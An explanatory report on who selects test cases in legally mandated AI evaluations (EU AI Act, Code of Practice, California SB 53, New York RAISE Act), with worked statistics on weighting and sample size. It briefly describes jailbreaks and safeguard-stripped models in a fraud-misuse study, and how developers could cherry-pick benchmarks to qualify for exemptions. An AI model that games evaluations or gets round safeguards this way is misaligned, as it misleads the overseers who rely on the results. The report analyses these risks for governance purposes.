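# Who selects the test distribution in mandated AI evaluations and why it matters

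## What a mandated evaluation is and what goes into its test distribution

An AI evaluation is a set of tasks for an AI model, together with rules for scoring the answers. The companies that build the most capable models run many evaluations by choice, but a mandated evaluation is one that a law, an official code or a government contract requires. For instance, under *Article 55* of the EU AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model "with systemic risk" (roughly, one capable and widespread enough to do harm across the EU market) must evaluate it with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The developer, which EU law calls the "provider", must also deliberately attack the model to find its weaknesses.

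That wording doesn't specify which questions the model gets, in which language, or from what kind of user. Somebody has to decide, and a model that passes on one selection can fail on another.

This gap was already a concern in 2024, when NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, collected the arguments for and against requiring such tests in *Required Evaluations*. Supporters wanted a check on false claims and risky systems. Opponents pointed to the cost, which a US Chamber of Commerce body put at hundreds of thousands of dollars per audit, and to the lack of standards to test against. Without an agreed test, a requirement to test leaves the content to whoever carries it out.

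### Where the obligation comes from

Binding duties like Article 55 are rare. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, went through the rules of twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer. Only the EU puts a binding evaluation duty on the company that builds the model. (Their sample leaves out the United States and China, and so also California's SB 53, a 2025 law on models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations.)

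A voluntary code can have nearly the same effect as a law. Developers can choose whether to sign the EU's Code of Practice, but those that sign can show that they comply with the AI Act by following the Code, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Developers that don't sign must still evaluate their models and show compliance another way. The Commission's power to demand information, access to models or a recall was due to start on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

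In the United States the federal pressure is informal. An executive order of June 2026 created a testing framework that developers may join voluntarily. Within a few weeks the government had used it to shape the release terms of two of the most powerful models, as Reddy (2026) recounts in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) describes the framework as voluntary "in name only", and Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes case-by-case interventions without clear rules. No statute compels the test, so it is a borderline case of a mandated evaluation, but a company that wants to release its model on time has reason to take it anyway. Anyone can read Article 55 and the Code, whereas the administration reportedly finalised its framework in August and declined to publish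 it.

### Suite, distribution and verdict

A test suite is the collection of prompts or tasks that evaluators run, with its scoring rules. The test distribution is the set of cases that the suite draws on, together with the weight each kind of case gets in the result. If questions about forged documents make up a tenth of the score, the distribution includes that weight as well as the questions. The deployment distribution is the set of requests the model receives in real use, together with how often each kind occurs. A coverage gap is a kind of real use or risk that the test leaves out or gives almost no weight. The verdict is the conclusion someone draws from the scores, such as "pass", "fail" or "risk acceptable".

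*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in a suite, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the distribution, the broader universe of similar questions. An estimate of generalized accuracy needs wider error bars because the evaluators could have drawn other questions. The difference between two models can therefore be statistically significant on the suite but not across the distribution.

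Generalized accuracy covers only questions similar to those in the suite. If every question is in English, statistical analysis of the results can't estimate accuracy in Hindi. Evaluators need a separate argument that results under test conditions also hold in real conditions, which they call external validity.

### From the legal duty to the verdict

*A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the steps with a real test of whether chatbots help people commit fraud. The researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models but usually has no power to compel companies. They did the study as research, not to meet a legal duty, but a developer under EU rules would have to make the same decisions in much the same order.

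Developers who follow the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code that deals with systemic risk, must always examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. Ordinary fraud is not on this list. A developer would mostly add it in a more open-ended step, where somebody has to decide that fraud counts as one of the risks the developer identifies under broad headings such as public security and society as a whole.

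A **threat scenario** specifies who causes the harm, how, and with what skill, tools and goal. The Code requires only that the number and detail of scenarios be "appropriate". Mai and colleagues studied incident databases, consulted police and policy experts, and chose romance scams, the impersonation of chief executives, and identity theft. They wrote a version of each for a lone criminal with few technical skills, a lone criminal with technical knowledge, and an organised group.

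**The tasks.** The researchers split a fraud into six stages: planning, gathering information on the target, forging an identity, making contact, evading detection and scaling up. They wrote an opening question and a follow-up for each stage, for a twelve-prompt conversation. Tasks like these are proxies, because nobody lets a model defraud real people as a test. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) points out that a model's failure at a proxy task is reassuring only if the model would have to succeed at that task to cause the real harm. If a fraudster can get the money without going through the tested steps, a low score is weak evidence that the model can't help with fraud.

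**The model version.** A model usually exists in several versions with different tools and safeguards. The European Commission's chapter covers the most advanced versions, the same versions with few or no safety measures, and the versions in wide use. Mai and colleagues ran their prompts on fourteen models, and the two that had been trained further to remove their safeguards gave the most usable help.

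**Elicitation** means bringing out what a model can do through better prompts, tools, more computing power or further training. Under the Code, developers must at least match the effort that the criminals in the scenario could make, and must match the tools and software the model will have in use. The fraud researchers kept the effort low. They tested without a jailbreak (an instruction meant to get round the safeguards), with a publicly available one, and with one of their own, but did not attempt expert-level attacks. Their finding of limited help applies to that level of effort.

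Evaluators who refine their elicitation prompts on the same items they later report will get an inflated score. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (a group of ten government members), recommends exploring on a handful of items, tuning on 70–80 per cent and keeping 20–30 per cent untouched for the final score.

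Mai and colleagues had another AI model, GPT-4.1, grade every answer on six-level scales for "actionability" and "information access". Actionability ran from refusal (1) through ready-to-use material (4) to a tool that carries out the task almost by itself (6). Information access measured how far the answer went beyond a basic web search. On actionability, GPT-4.1's agreement with human experts was 0.72, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.85 among the experts themselves.

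The share of answers that score low depends on the scale. On the actionability scale, 88.5 per cent of answers scored one or two, meaning they were refusals or gave generic information. Only 67.5 per cent of the same answers scored that low on information access, so nearly a third were better than a basic search.

The method for combining scores also matters. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends using an average for typical performance and worst-case statistics for risk. The fraud researchers ran each test five times. A criminal can ask again until something works, so the most helpful of the five answers is arguably a better measure of this threat than the mean.

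Across all fourteen models, 5.6 per cent of answers scored four or higher on actionability. Whether that is acceptable depends on the threshold. Mai and colleagues judged the overall uplift to criminals "relatively minimal", but the same scores would fail under a rule that forbids any ready-to-use material. Under the European Commission's chapter, developers define measurable tiers of capability for each of the four named risks, including at least one that the model has not reached. They add a safety margin for errors such as weak elicitation, and go ahead only if they determine that the risk is acceptable.

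The developer then sends the EU's AI Office a report containing its justification, the results, and a description of the tasks, the scoring and the elicitation, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Public reporting is much less detailed. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) analysed published results for 5,816 models and found that 96.5 per cent of the entries lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test.

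### The choices inside the distribution

Most of the decisions that define a test distribution have no single right answer. The table compares the choices in the fraud test with alternatives that an equally careful evaluator could defend. In the table, an agent is an AI system that plans and carries out tasks over many steps, using tools, and a scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act.

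| Choice | Fraud test by Mai and colleagues | Another possible choice |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Half openly criminal, half posing as research, teaching or creative work | Wording from real conversations or seized scam scripts |
| Languages | English, in the sample prompts | The languages of the victims, or two languages mixed in one chat |
| User populations | Lone criminals with and without technical skill; an organised group | Ordinary users too, such as someone asking whether a message is a scam |
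| Threat scenarios | Romance scams, executive impersonation, identity theft | Investment fraud, fake online shops |
| Tools and scaffold | Text only; web search for some models | An agent with an email account and notes on each victim |
| Number of turns | Twelve prompts, the same whatever the model answers | One prompt, or a tester who adapts to each answer |
| Weights | Equal numbers of prompts for each fraud, type of criminal and stage | Weights by reported cases or by money lost |

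Some of these choices involve trade-offs, such as using twelve fixed prompts. Keeping the prompts fixed let the researchers isolate the effect of framing, and they found that models gave more help when requests were split into innocent-sounding pieces than when they were openly criminal. A suite with only the openly criminal half would have made the models look safer. But a real scammer would respond to a refusal, and a test that allowed for this would be more realistic but harder to repeat identically on another model.

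The weight given to each type of prompt gets less attention than the prompts themselves, and it is easy to set without noticing. In the fraud test, each of the three frauds gets a third of the prompts. Identity fraud makes up 59 per cent of reported fraud cases in the UK figures that Mai and colleagues cite, so weighting by cases would nearly double its share. Weighting by money might favour a different fraud. Neither method gives the deployment distribution, which depends on how often people ask a chatbot for help with each fraud. When a model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer holds most of the records that could show how often they ask.

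Convenience also affects which tasks go into the test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that automatic grading creates pressure to test whatever a machine can score easily. A forged letter, for example, is easier to grade from text than weeks of emotional manipulation.

### Who writes, who runs, who judges

Several parties could make these choices. The developer knows its model best and has the most to gain from a pass. A regulator, such as the AI Office, has legal power over the developer. An institute has technical staff and often has access to classified knowledge, but it usually lacks that power. An outside evaluator is independent of the developer and runs tests itself. A standards body writes methods for others to use. For example, NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* covers choosing benchmarks,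 running them and reporting the results, and adoption is voluntary.

When people ask whether an evaluation is "independent", they tend to run together three separate questions.

- Who writes the tests? The writer picks the scenarios, prompts and weights, and so fixes the distribution.
- Who runs them? The runner controls the model version, the settings and the effort that goes into elicitation.
- Who judges the result? The judge sets the threshold and decides what follows from crossing it.

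An outside firm that runs a developer's own test suite is independent only in how it runs the tests, since the developer chose them. Under the American framework, Reddy reports, security agencies write a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities, and developers ask whether an unreleased model qualifies under it. In the fraud study, one institute wrote the tests with help from the police, ran them and drew the conclusion, but no decision about any product depended on the result.

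*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes having standards bodies develop the criteria, separate independent organisations run the evaluations, and an arbitration authority issue binding rulings on disputes. Companies would pay into a mandatory common fund so that none of them hires its own evaluator.

Any such division depends on access to the model. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that developers decide who may examine their models and in what form. A well-written test is of little use to someone who cannot get access to the right version of the model.

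A model's score on a test of the same name can also depend on who runs it. Reuel and colleagues found that where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5 per cent threshold in about half of the cases. Such comparisons are rarely possible, because only one party had reported a result for 98.2 per cent of model-benchmark pairs. Almost every evaluation body that Schwab and colleagues mapped lacks the power to act on its findings.

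## How the mix of test cases changes the verdict

A model's overall failure rate on a test is an average across the kinds of cases in it. If the model rarely fails on one kind and often fails on another, the overall rate depends on how much of each the test contains. Whoever sets those proportions can therefore raise or lower that rate without changing the model.

In symbols, the overall failure rate is

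$$R = \sum_g w_g \, r_g$$

where $r_g$ is the model's failure rate on group $g$ and $w_g$ is that group's weight. The weights add up to 1. Usually a group's weight is simply its share of the cases, but evaluators can also apply weights after scoring.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a model fails on 0.4 per cent of English chats, 3 per cent of chats in other languages and 12 per cent of agent tasks, and a rule allows an overall failure rate of at most 1 per cent.

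| English chat | Other languages | Agent tasks | Overall failure rate | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 0% | 0.53% | Pass |
| 60% | 35% | 5% | 1.89% | Fail |
| One third | One third | One third | 5.13% | Fail |

The first result is 0.95 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 3 = 0.53. In the second mix, agent tasks are only one case in twenty but contribute 0.6 of the 1.89 points, while all the English chats together contribute 0.24.

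All three mixes are plausible. The first could describe a chatbot with mostly English-speaking customers, and the second could describe a global product that some people use as an agent. Evaluators get the third if they have no data on real use and write the same number of cases for each group.

If the suite contains only English chat and agent tasks, the overall rate is 0.4 + 11.6*a* per cent, where *a* is the share of agent tasks. The rate reaches 1 per cent when *a* is 0.6/11.6, or about 5.2 per cent. Without chance variation, this model would pass a suite of 1,000 cases with 51 agent tasks and fail one with 52.

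The 11.6 is the gap between the two failure rates. The larger the gap, the more the weights affect the overall failure rate. If a model failed equally often on every type of test case, the weights would make no difference.

### Averages and worst groups

A rule could instead apply the limit to each group separately, so that the verdict depends on the worst group. The invented model then fails at 12 per cent, however the groups are weighted.

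Judging a model by its worst group's failure rate removes the power to set weights, but whoever selects the tests can still decide what counts as a group. Leaving out agent tasks lowers the worst rate to 3 per cent, and leaving out the other languages as well lowers it to 0.4 per cent, so the model passes. Merging groups can also lower the rate. A single "English" group of 96 per cent chats and 4 per cent agent tasks has a failure rate of 0.86 per cent, which is under the limit.

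A worst-group rule also needs many more cases, because the highest of several noisy failure rates tends to exceed the true highest rate. Suppose the model's true failure rate is 0.8 per cent in each of ten groups, and each group is tested on 100 cases. The model meets the limit in every group, but about 88 per cent of the time at least one group will show two or more failures, a measured rate of at least 2 per cent.

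Which rule is better depends on who bears the failures. In an average, good results in one group can offset bad results in another. That seems reasonable for small errors that everyone encounters occasionally. It is harder to defend if the failures fall mostly on people who write in one language, because they experience their own group's failure rate rather than the average.

### What reweighting can and can't fix

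If the evaluators publish a failure rate for each group, anyone who disagrees with the weights can substitute their own. A regulator who thinks the 95/5/0 mix should have been 70/30/0 can calculate an overall failure rate of 1.18 per cent, which is a fail, without running the model again.

But the new figure is less precise. In a suite of 1,000 cases with the original mix, only 50 are in other languages. One extra failure among those 50 adds 0.1 percentage points to the overall rate at the original weight of 5 per cent, but 0.6 at a weight of 30 per cent.

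Reweighting can't correct for a group that nobody sampled, because there is no failure rate to multiply by the group's share of use. Suppose real use is 90 per cent English chat, 5 per cent other languages and 5 per cent agent tasks, and the test suite has no agent tasks. The two tested groups contribute 0.51 percentage points to the overall failure rate. The agent tasks contribute between 0 and 5 points, so the overall rate is between 0.51 and 5.51 per cent. The model meets the limit only if it fails on fewer than about 9.8 per cent of agent tasks, and the chat results don't show whether it does.

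The same problem can go unnoticed within a group. If all 50 cases in "other languages" are in French and Spanish, giving the group more weight improves the estimate for French and Spanish speakers but leaves Hindi untested.

### What zero failures in 300 cases proves

Evaluators often want to show that failures are rare, and the cleanest result is a test with no failures at all. If the true failure rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of *n* cases in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a rate of 1 per cent and 300 cases, that is 0.99^300, or about 4.9 per cent. A model that fails 1 per cent of the time or more would therefore get through 300 cases cleanly less than one time in twenty. This is what it means to say, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. (A handy approximation for other sample sizes is 3/*n*.)

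The bound holds only for the distribution that the 300 cases came from, so if they were all English chats, it doesn't cover other languages. If the evaluators spread the cases evenly over ten languages, the bound covers the average across the ten. Each language then has only 30 cases, and 30 clean cases show that the rate for that language is below about 9.5 per cent.

Certifying each of the ten languages at 1 per cent takes about 300 cases per language, or 3,000 in total. This gives 95 per cent confidence for each language separately. Being 95 per cent confident that all ten bounds hold at once takes about 5,300 cases in total, using the simplest correction.

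A zero-failure rule can also reject a model that meets the limit. The invented model has a true failure rate of 0.53 per cent on the 95/5/0 mix, well inside the limit, but it would complete 300 cases without a failure only about 20 per cent of the time.

The figure of 300 also appears in practice. METR, an independent evaluator, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in working time for a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. In a January note on the limits of this measure, METR (2026) estimated that measuring a horizon at 99 per cent reliability would take about 300 "highly diverse" tasks in each band of task lengths. Without that diversity, the suite could leave out the kinds of work at which the AI fails in practice. Almost all the tasks would also have to be free of errors. If 2 per cent were broken, no model could score above 98 per cent, and every model's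 99 per cent horizon would be measured as zero.

Test cases can also easily fail to be independent. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) gives the example of SWE-bench, a programming benchmark whose tasks come from a fixed set of code repositories. Tasks from the same repository share a codebase, which can raise or lower all models' results on those tasks together. In the extreme case, 300 prompts might consist of ten variants of each of 30 scenarios, with all ten variants of a scenario always succeeding or failing together. The evaluators would then have only 30 independent observations, and the bound would be 9.5 per cent.

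### Sampling error and selection error

Testing more cases reduces sampling error, which comes from chance in which cases the evaluators drew from their chosen distribution. It does not reduce selection error, which arises when that distribution differs from the one the verdict is supposed to cover.

In the invented example, suppose real use follows the 60/35/5 mix, so the true rate is 1.89 per cent, but the evaluators test on the 95/5/0 mix. With 1,000 cases, they can expect a result of 0.53 per cent, give or take about 0.45 points. With 100,000 cases, the margin shrinks to about 0.05 points, which makes the evaluators much more confident in an estimate that is still 1.36 points too low.

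The wider error bars that NIST recommends for generalized accuracy deal only with sampling error.

Even the wording of a prompt can cause selection error. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) tested five models on 370 harmful requests in five forms each, using methods such as translating a request into another language and back, or mixing two languages in one sentence. No single rewording was consistently the most dangerous. Of 20 comparisons, six showed a statistically clear effect, and in most of those the rewording made the model safer. The paper concludes that a safety score should carry extra uncertainty for wording, because running the same prompt repeatedly gives a more precise result for that wording but doesn't show how other wordings would change it.

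### When a test shouldn't match real use

For some purposes, such as estimating how often ordinary customers get a bad answer, the ideal test copies the deployment distribution. But a risk assessment may rightly include a much larger share of dangerous cases than real use does.

Suppose (again, an invented figure) that one conversation in a million is a serious request for help with making a pathogen. A random sample of 10,000 real conversations would have about a 1 per cent chance of containing one. If the model helped every time, its overall failure rate would rise by just 0.0001 percentage points, too little to detect with a 1 per cent limit. On a service with a billion conversations a month, the model would still give such help in a thousand of them.

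The expected harm from a group of cases depends on how often they occur, how often the model fails on them and how severe each failure is. A plain failure rate leaves out severity. The EU's Code of Practice in effect accounts for it by requiring developers to examine four named risks, however rarely they come up in ordinary use. Past frequency is also a poor guide when people are looking for a weakness, because they will use whatever works.

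Evaluators can oversample dangerous cases without giving them a large weight in a combined score. For example, they can write 300 pathogen cases to get a reasonably precise failure rate for that group, and set a separate limit for that rate. If they also want an estimate for everyday use, they can weight the group by its real frequency.

A model's raw score on a suite of deliberately harmful queries doesn't forecast how often it will fail in ordinary use. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) ran one such benchmark, HarmEval, on 13 open models, and its own scoring method flagged 57 per cent of the answers. That doesn't mean that more than half of ordinary conversations with these models go wrong.

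### Measured effects of changing the tasks

HarmEval was one of five safety benchmarks in that study, all with harm categories based on AI companies' usage policies. Khan and Hadfield-Menell separated each benchmark into its prompts and its scorer (the judge model with its instructions and scale), and ran all 25 combinations. A model's unsafe rate typically varied with a standard deviation of 9.9 percentage points when they swapped only the prompts, and 15.5 points when they swapped only the scorer. The scorer mattered more for 8 of the 13 models, but Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison suggestive because the sample was small.

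The scorer determines what counts as a failure, so every $r_g$ in the formula depends on it. On prompts from the ForbiddenQuestions benchmark, the unsafe rate was 97 per cent with the benchmark's own scorer and about 12 per cent with the strictest of the other scorers.

Rankings changed too, but mainly in the middle. Gemma-2 was always among the three safest models, and two models with their safeguards removed were always among the four least safe. A model fine-tuned for finance moved across nine of the thirteen positions. So any of these benchmarks would probably identify a very unsafe model, but the verdict on a borderline one could easily depend on which benchmark was used.

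Two evaluators could use the same categories, and both devote a tenth of their suite to "privacy", but still be testing rather different things. The benchmarks ranked the models in much the same order for fraud, with an average correlation of 0.84 (1 would mean identical rankings), but the average for privacy was 0.29.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six leading models from February 2026 on four benchmarks covering bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and appropriate refusal. Across 60,112 scored answers, the choice of benchmark explained 15.1 per cent of the variation in outcomes, and the scaffold only 0.5 per cent. But the scaffold changed some models' scores substantially, and in opposite directions. With one scaffold, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points lower on the sycophancy benchmark and Llama 4 scored 18.8 points higher.

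In a separate experiment, asking the same questions in open-ended rather than multiple-choice form shifted measured safety by about 5 to 20 points on most benchmarks. On sycophancy, it also changed the top-ranked model from GPT-5.2 to Opus 4.6. The two formats need different scoring methods, so the shift may not reflect a change in how safely the models behave.

Gringras also estimated the reliability of a single combined safety score at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.88. The interval is too wide to show that combined scores are useless, but it is a good reason not to base a release decision on one.

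Capability estimates can also change, even when the evaluator is trying to keep measuring the same thing. METR (2026) published new time horizons based on 228 tasks instead of 170. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55 per cent, from 138 to 214 minutes, while one GPT-4 version's horizon fell by 57 per cent, from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

Some of this was random noise, and a small part came from new testing software. Most of the new estimates also fell within the old confidence intervals. But METR thinks the added tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and says the exercise showed how important it is to define that distribution.

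Capability scores can also affect which models must be evaluated. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, reviewed about 110 studies of benchmarks' shortcomings. They note that the EU AI Act relies on benchmarks to classify general-purpose models as having systemic risk. The evaluation duty applies to models in that category.

The choice of users can matter as much as the choice of tasks. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 89,000 votes, covering 52 models and 116 languages, from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers to their own prompts. Grok-4 ranked in the top five overall but last in the votes for Afro-Asiatic languages, the family that includes Arabic and Hebrew. The overall ranking hid this disagreement between language groups, though the votes measure what people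 like rather than what is safe.

Some benchmarks are less sensitive to the mix of test cases. *NFTBench* (2026), which tests agents on tasks involving NFTs (digital ownership records on a blockchain), compared 15 models under three weightings. The top three stayed the same, and the largest move was from fourth place to sixth. In *DashArena* (2026), which tests how well models build interactive data dashboards, giving every topic equal weight changed the ranking only by swapping two models that were already too close to separate. Removing any one topic moved no model by more than two places.

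Both benchmarks cover a single kind of work, which may explain the difference. Reweighting changes a ranking only if some models are relatively better at one group of tasks and others at another, and that is less likely among dashboard tasks than between chat and agent work. *DashArena* also reports that agreement between the full ranking and rankings from random subsets of its 120 tasks rose from 0.81 for subsets of 25 tasks to 0.945 for subsets of 100. This shows that sampling error shrinks as subsets grow, but it can't reveal selection error, because all the subsets came from the same 120 tasks.

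Changing the test cases can also move several models across a fixed pass mark without changing their ranking, because nearly all the scores can rise together. In *NFTBench*, removing one template with eight tasks raised the scores of 14 of the 15 models, by as much as 0.061. For comparison, the gap between GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash on the full set was 0.147.

<!-- Note for the editor: this section leaves out Zhou et al., "General scales unlock AI evaluation", although the remit asks for it. The researcher's note records that the Nature page was refused as "not to be used", with a notice not to seek it elsewhere, and leaves it to you to decide whether that covers the preprint. No decision is recorded, so nothing here draws on the preprint. If you clear it, it belongs under "Measured effects of changing the tasks". -->

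## Laws that let developers choose their own tests

In the EU, California and New York, the company that builds a powerful model also chooses most of the test cases. The laws allow this implicitly, because they describe the qualities of a good test or the documents a company must publish, but don't name a particular test.

### From Article 55 to the developer's own suite

Article 55 of the EU AI Act calls for evaluations to follow "standardised protocols", but a few months after the Act became law, Paskov, Berglund and Smith (2024) wrote that no standards existed to promote the quality or legitimacy of such evaluations. Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following an approved code of practice, following an official European standard once one exists, or convincing the Commission that another method is adequate.

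Many of the best-known developers chose the Code of Practice. The European Commission lists 21 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, drew up that chapter as independent experts. It turns the duty to evaluate into a series of decisions, and the developer makes nearly all of them:

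1. The developer writes a framework, which describes how it will assess risks and what level of risk it will accept. The AI Office receives an unredacted copy.
2. During development, the developer runs "lighter-touch" evaluations at trigger points that it sets itself. These don't have to meet the chapter's quality rules.
3. Before release, it evaluates the model fully for each systemic risk. It picks the methods, and the chapter offers only examples, such as question sets, benchmarks, simulated attacks and studies of how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. Some of the testing must be open-ended, to find behaviour that nobody expected.
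4. It decides whether the risk is acceptable.
5. It gives the AI Office its report by the day of release, or up to 15 business days later if the Office accepts an interim version.

Unless an exception applies, outside evaluators must test the model too. The AI Office doesn't approve the tests in advance. It can object once it has the report, but by then the developer has chosen and run the tests and has usually released the model.

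The methods must be "appropriate" and at least "state of the art". Samwald and colleagues define the state of the art as going beyond best practice, and best practice as whatever is "accepted amongst providers" of such models as working best. The standard therefore starts from what the companies already do. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the chairs of the drafting group said they had assumed that the chapter would cover only about 5 to 15 developers. The others may have to catch up if one company improves its tests, but if they all leave out the same kind of case, the definition gives the AI Office little basis for objecting. The chairs also asked the Office to keep issuing guidance on how to comply, which could leave developers less choice.

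### What "external validity" asks for

Appendix 3.1 of the chapter requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, all of which Paskov and colleagues had proposed. Internal validity means that the result is accurate for the test itself. A developer can show it with large enough samples, repeated runs and proof that the test data didn't leak into training. Reproducibility means that other people get consistent results from the same data, code and settings. Neither has much to do with which cases go into the test, so a suite of 10,000 English chat prompts could fully meet both requirements without containing any agent tasks.

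External validity requires that the results be good enough to stand in for how the model behaves outside the test. A developer may show this by documenting the test environment, its diversity, and "the ways in which it diverges from the real-world context".

The chapter sets no minimum degree of resemblance between the test and real use, and it doesn't specify whose use the test should resemble or how much weight each kind of use should get. A developer that tests only in English could record this as a divergence and argue that it has done its documentation. The AI Office could reply that documenting a gap is only one kind of evidence, and that a test with a large enough gap is no proxy for real use. The chapter gives no way to decide how large a gap is too large.

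Some of this vagueness is hard to avoid, because a rule that tests must mirror real use would fail for rare dangers such as help with pathogens. A better rule would require tests to match real use in some respects, such as the tools a model has, but not in how often each request occurs. The chapter's rule on elicitation partly does this.

Other provisions also encourage tests that reflect real use. Developers must gather information from outside the model, such as incident databases or interviews with the public, and use it to design their evaluations. After release they must monitor the model, and they must update their report if something "materially undermine[s] the external validity" of the tests. Either way, they must generally send the AI Office an update on their most capable models every six months. A mismatch between the tests and real use can therefore be found later, though usually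 the developer has to notice it.

A company's framework can be as general as the Code. METR (2025) published a template framework that includes a commitment to scientific standards for internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A company could adopt that commitment without committing to any named test.

### The "similarly safe or safer" route

A developer that releases a weaker model can avoid part of this work by comparing it with a "safe reference model". The reference can be a model that has been through the full assessment, or one that was already on the market when the chapter came out in July 2025. The developer must know the reference model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. Under Appendix 2.2, the new model then counts as "similarly safe or safer" for a given risk if it meets three conditions:

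- The developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to come about.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin of error, on every relevant "light-weight" benchmark. The benchmarks must be state of the art.
- No known difference between the two models, for example in their safeguards, would foreseeably raise the risk by a material amount.

*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk about the Code, explains the idea with Anthropic's Claude models. If Anthropic trains Opus, its largest model, at the same time as the smaller Sonnet and Haiku, shows that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to the other two, it has little left to do for them. This seems sensible because it concentrates effort on the model most likely to be dangerous.

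The exemptions are substantial. A model that qualifies for every risk needs no outside evaluation, and its developer doesn't have to offer independent evaluators free access after release, send six-monthly updates or publish a summary of its report. The chapter also refers to "exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full assessment, but doesn't clearly list what the developer may skip in its own testing.

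The developer picks the benchmarks that help decide whether a model qualifies. In an invented example, ten benchmarks are relevant to a risk, and the new model scores clearly higher than the reference on two of them but no higher on the other eight. If the developer runs all ten, the model doesn't qualify. If the developer runs three at random, it misses both of the benchmarks with higher scores 47 per cent of the time.

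A developer that runs only a few benchmarks is also more likely to qualify by chance than a careful one that runs many. When two models are equally capable, the new one will score higher on about half of the benchmarks through luck alone. It has a one in eight chance of scoring no higher on any of three independent benchmarks, and about a one in a thousand chance with ten. The margin of error and a provision that lets developers disregard minor increases in capability reduce this advantage but do not eliminate it.

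The remaining conditions limit deliberate abuse. If a developer saw the two higher scores and left them out, it would have reasonable grounds to suspect a greater risk, so the model wouldn't qualify. But it might have no such grounds if it never ran those two benchmarks.

The developer must justify its claim to the AI Office. Outsiders may never learn which benchmarks it used, because it needn't publish a summary for models that qualify. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

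### California and New York: a duty to keep one's own promises

California's SB 53 puts its main duties on "large frontier developers", which have annual revenue above $500 million and a model over the law's computing limit. These companies must publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework" (text archived by AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk and its use of outside assessors and of national and international standards.

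The law sets no minimum number or type of tests. On the wording alone, a company could comply by checking for bioweapons risk with one benchmark or with twenty, as long as it follows its own framework.

A large developer that releases a model must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and state how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also list the languages the model supports, but it does not have to test the model in them. It can redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details if it describes what it removed and why. A system card, the document many companies already publish with a new model, is enough if it contains the required information.

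Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a law firm's analysis, contrasts California's public disclosures with the EU's, which go to regulators. Californians can read a summary, while the EU's AI Office receives the task descriptions, scoring methods and sample outputs needed to question the choice of tests.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it close to California's law. The amended act is more specific about documents than about tests.

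Much of the amended text of the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repeats SB 53 almost word for word, but the framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Violations include a large developer's failure to follow its own framework. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can add reporting and publication requirements. It could use that power to find out more about the tests, although the Act doesn't expressly let it choose them.

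Because companies can be fined for breaking their commitments, a company that commits to a long list of tests takes on more legal risk than one that commits to a short list. Under both laws, a company may also change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Earlier drafts of both laws required outside audits, according to a California State Assembly analysis and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), but the final texts don't.

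### Federal agencies as customers

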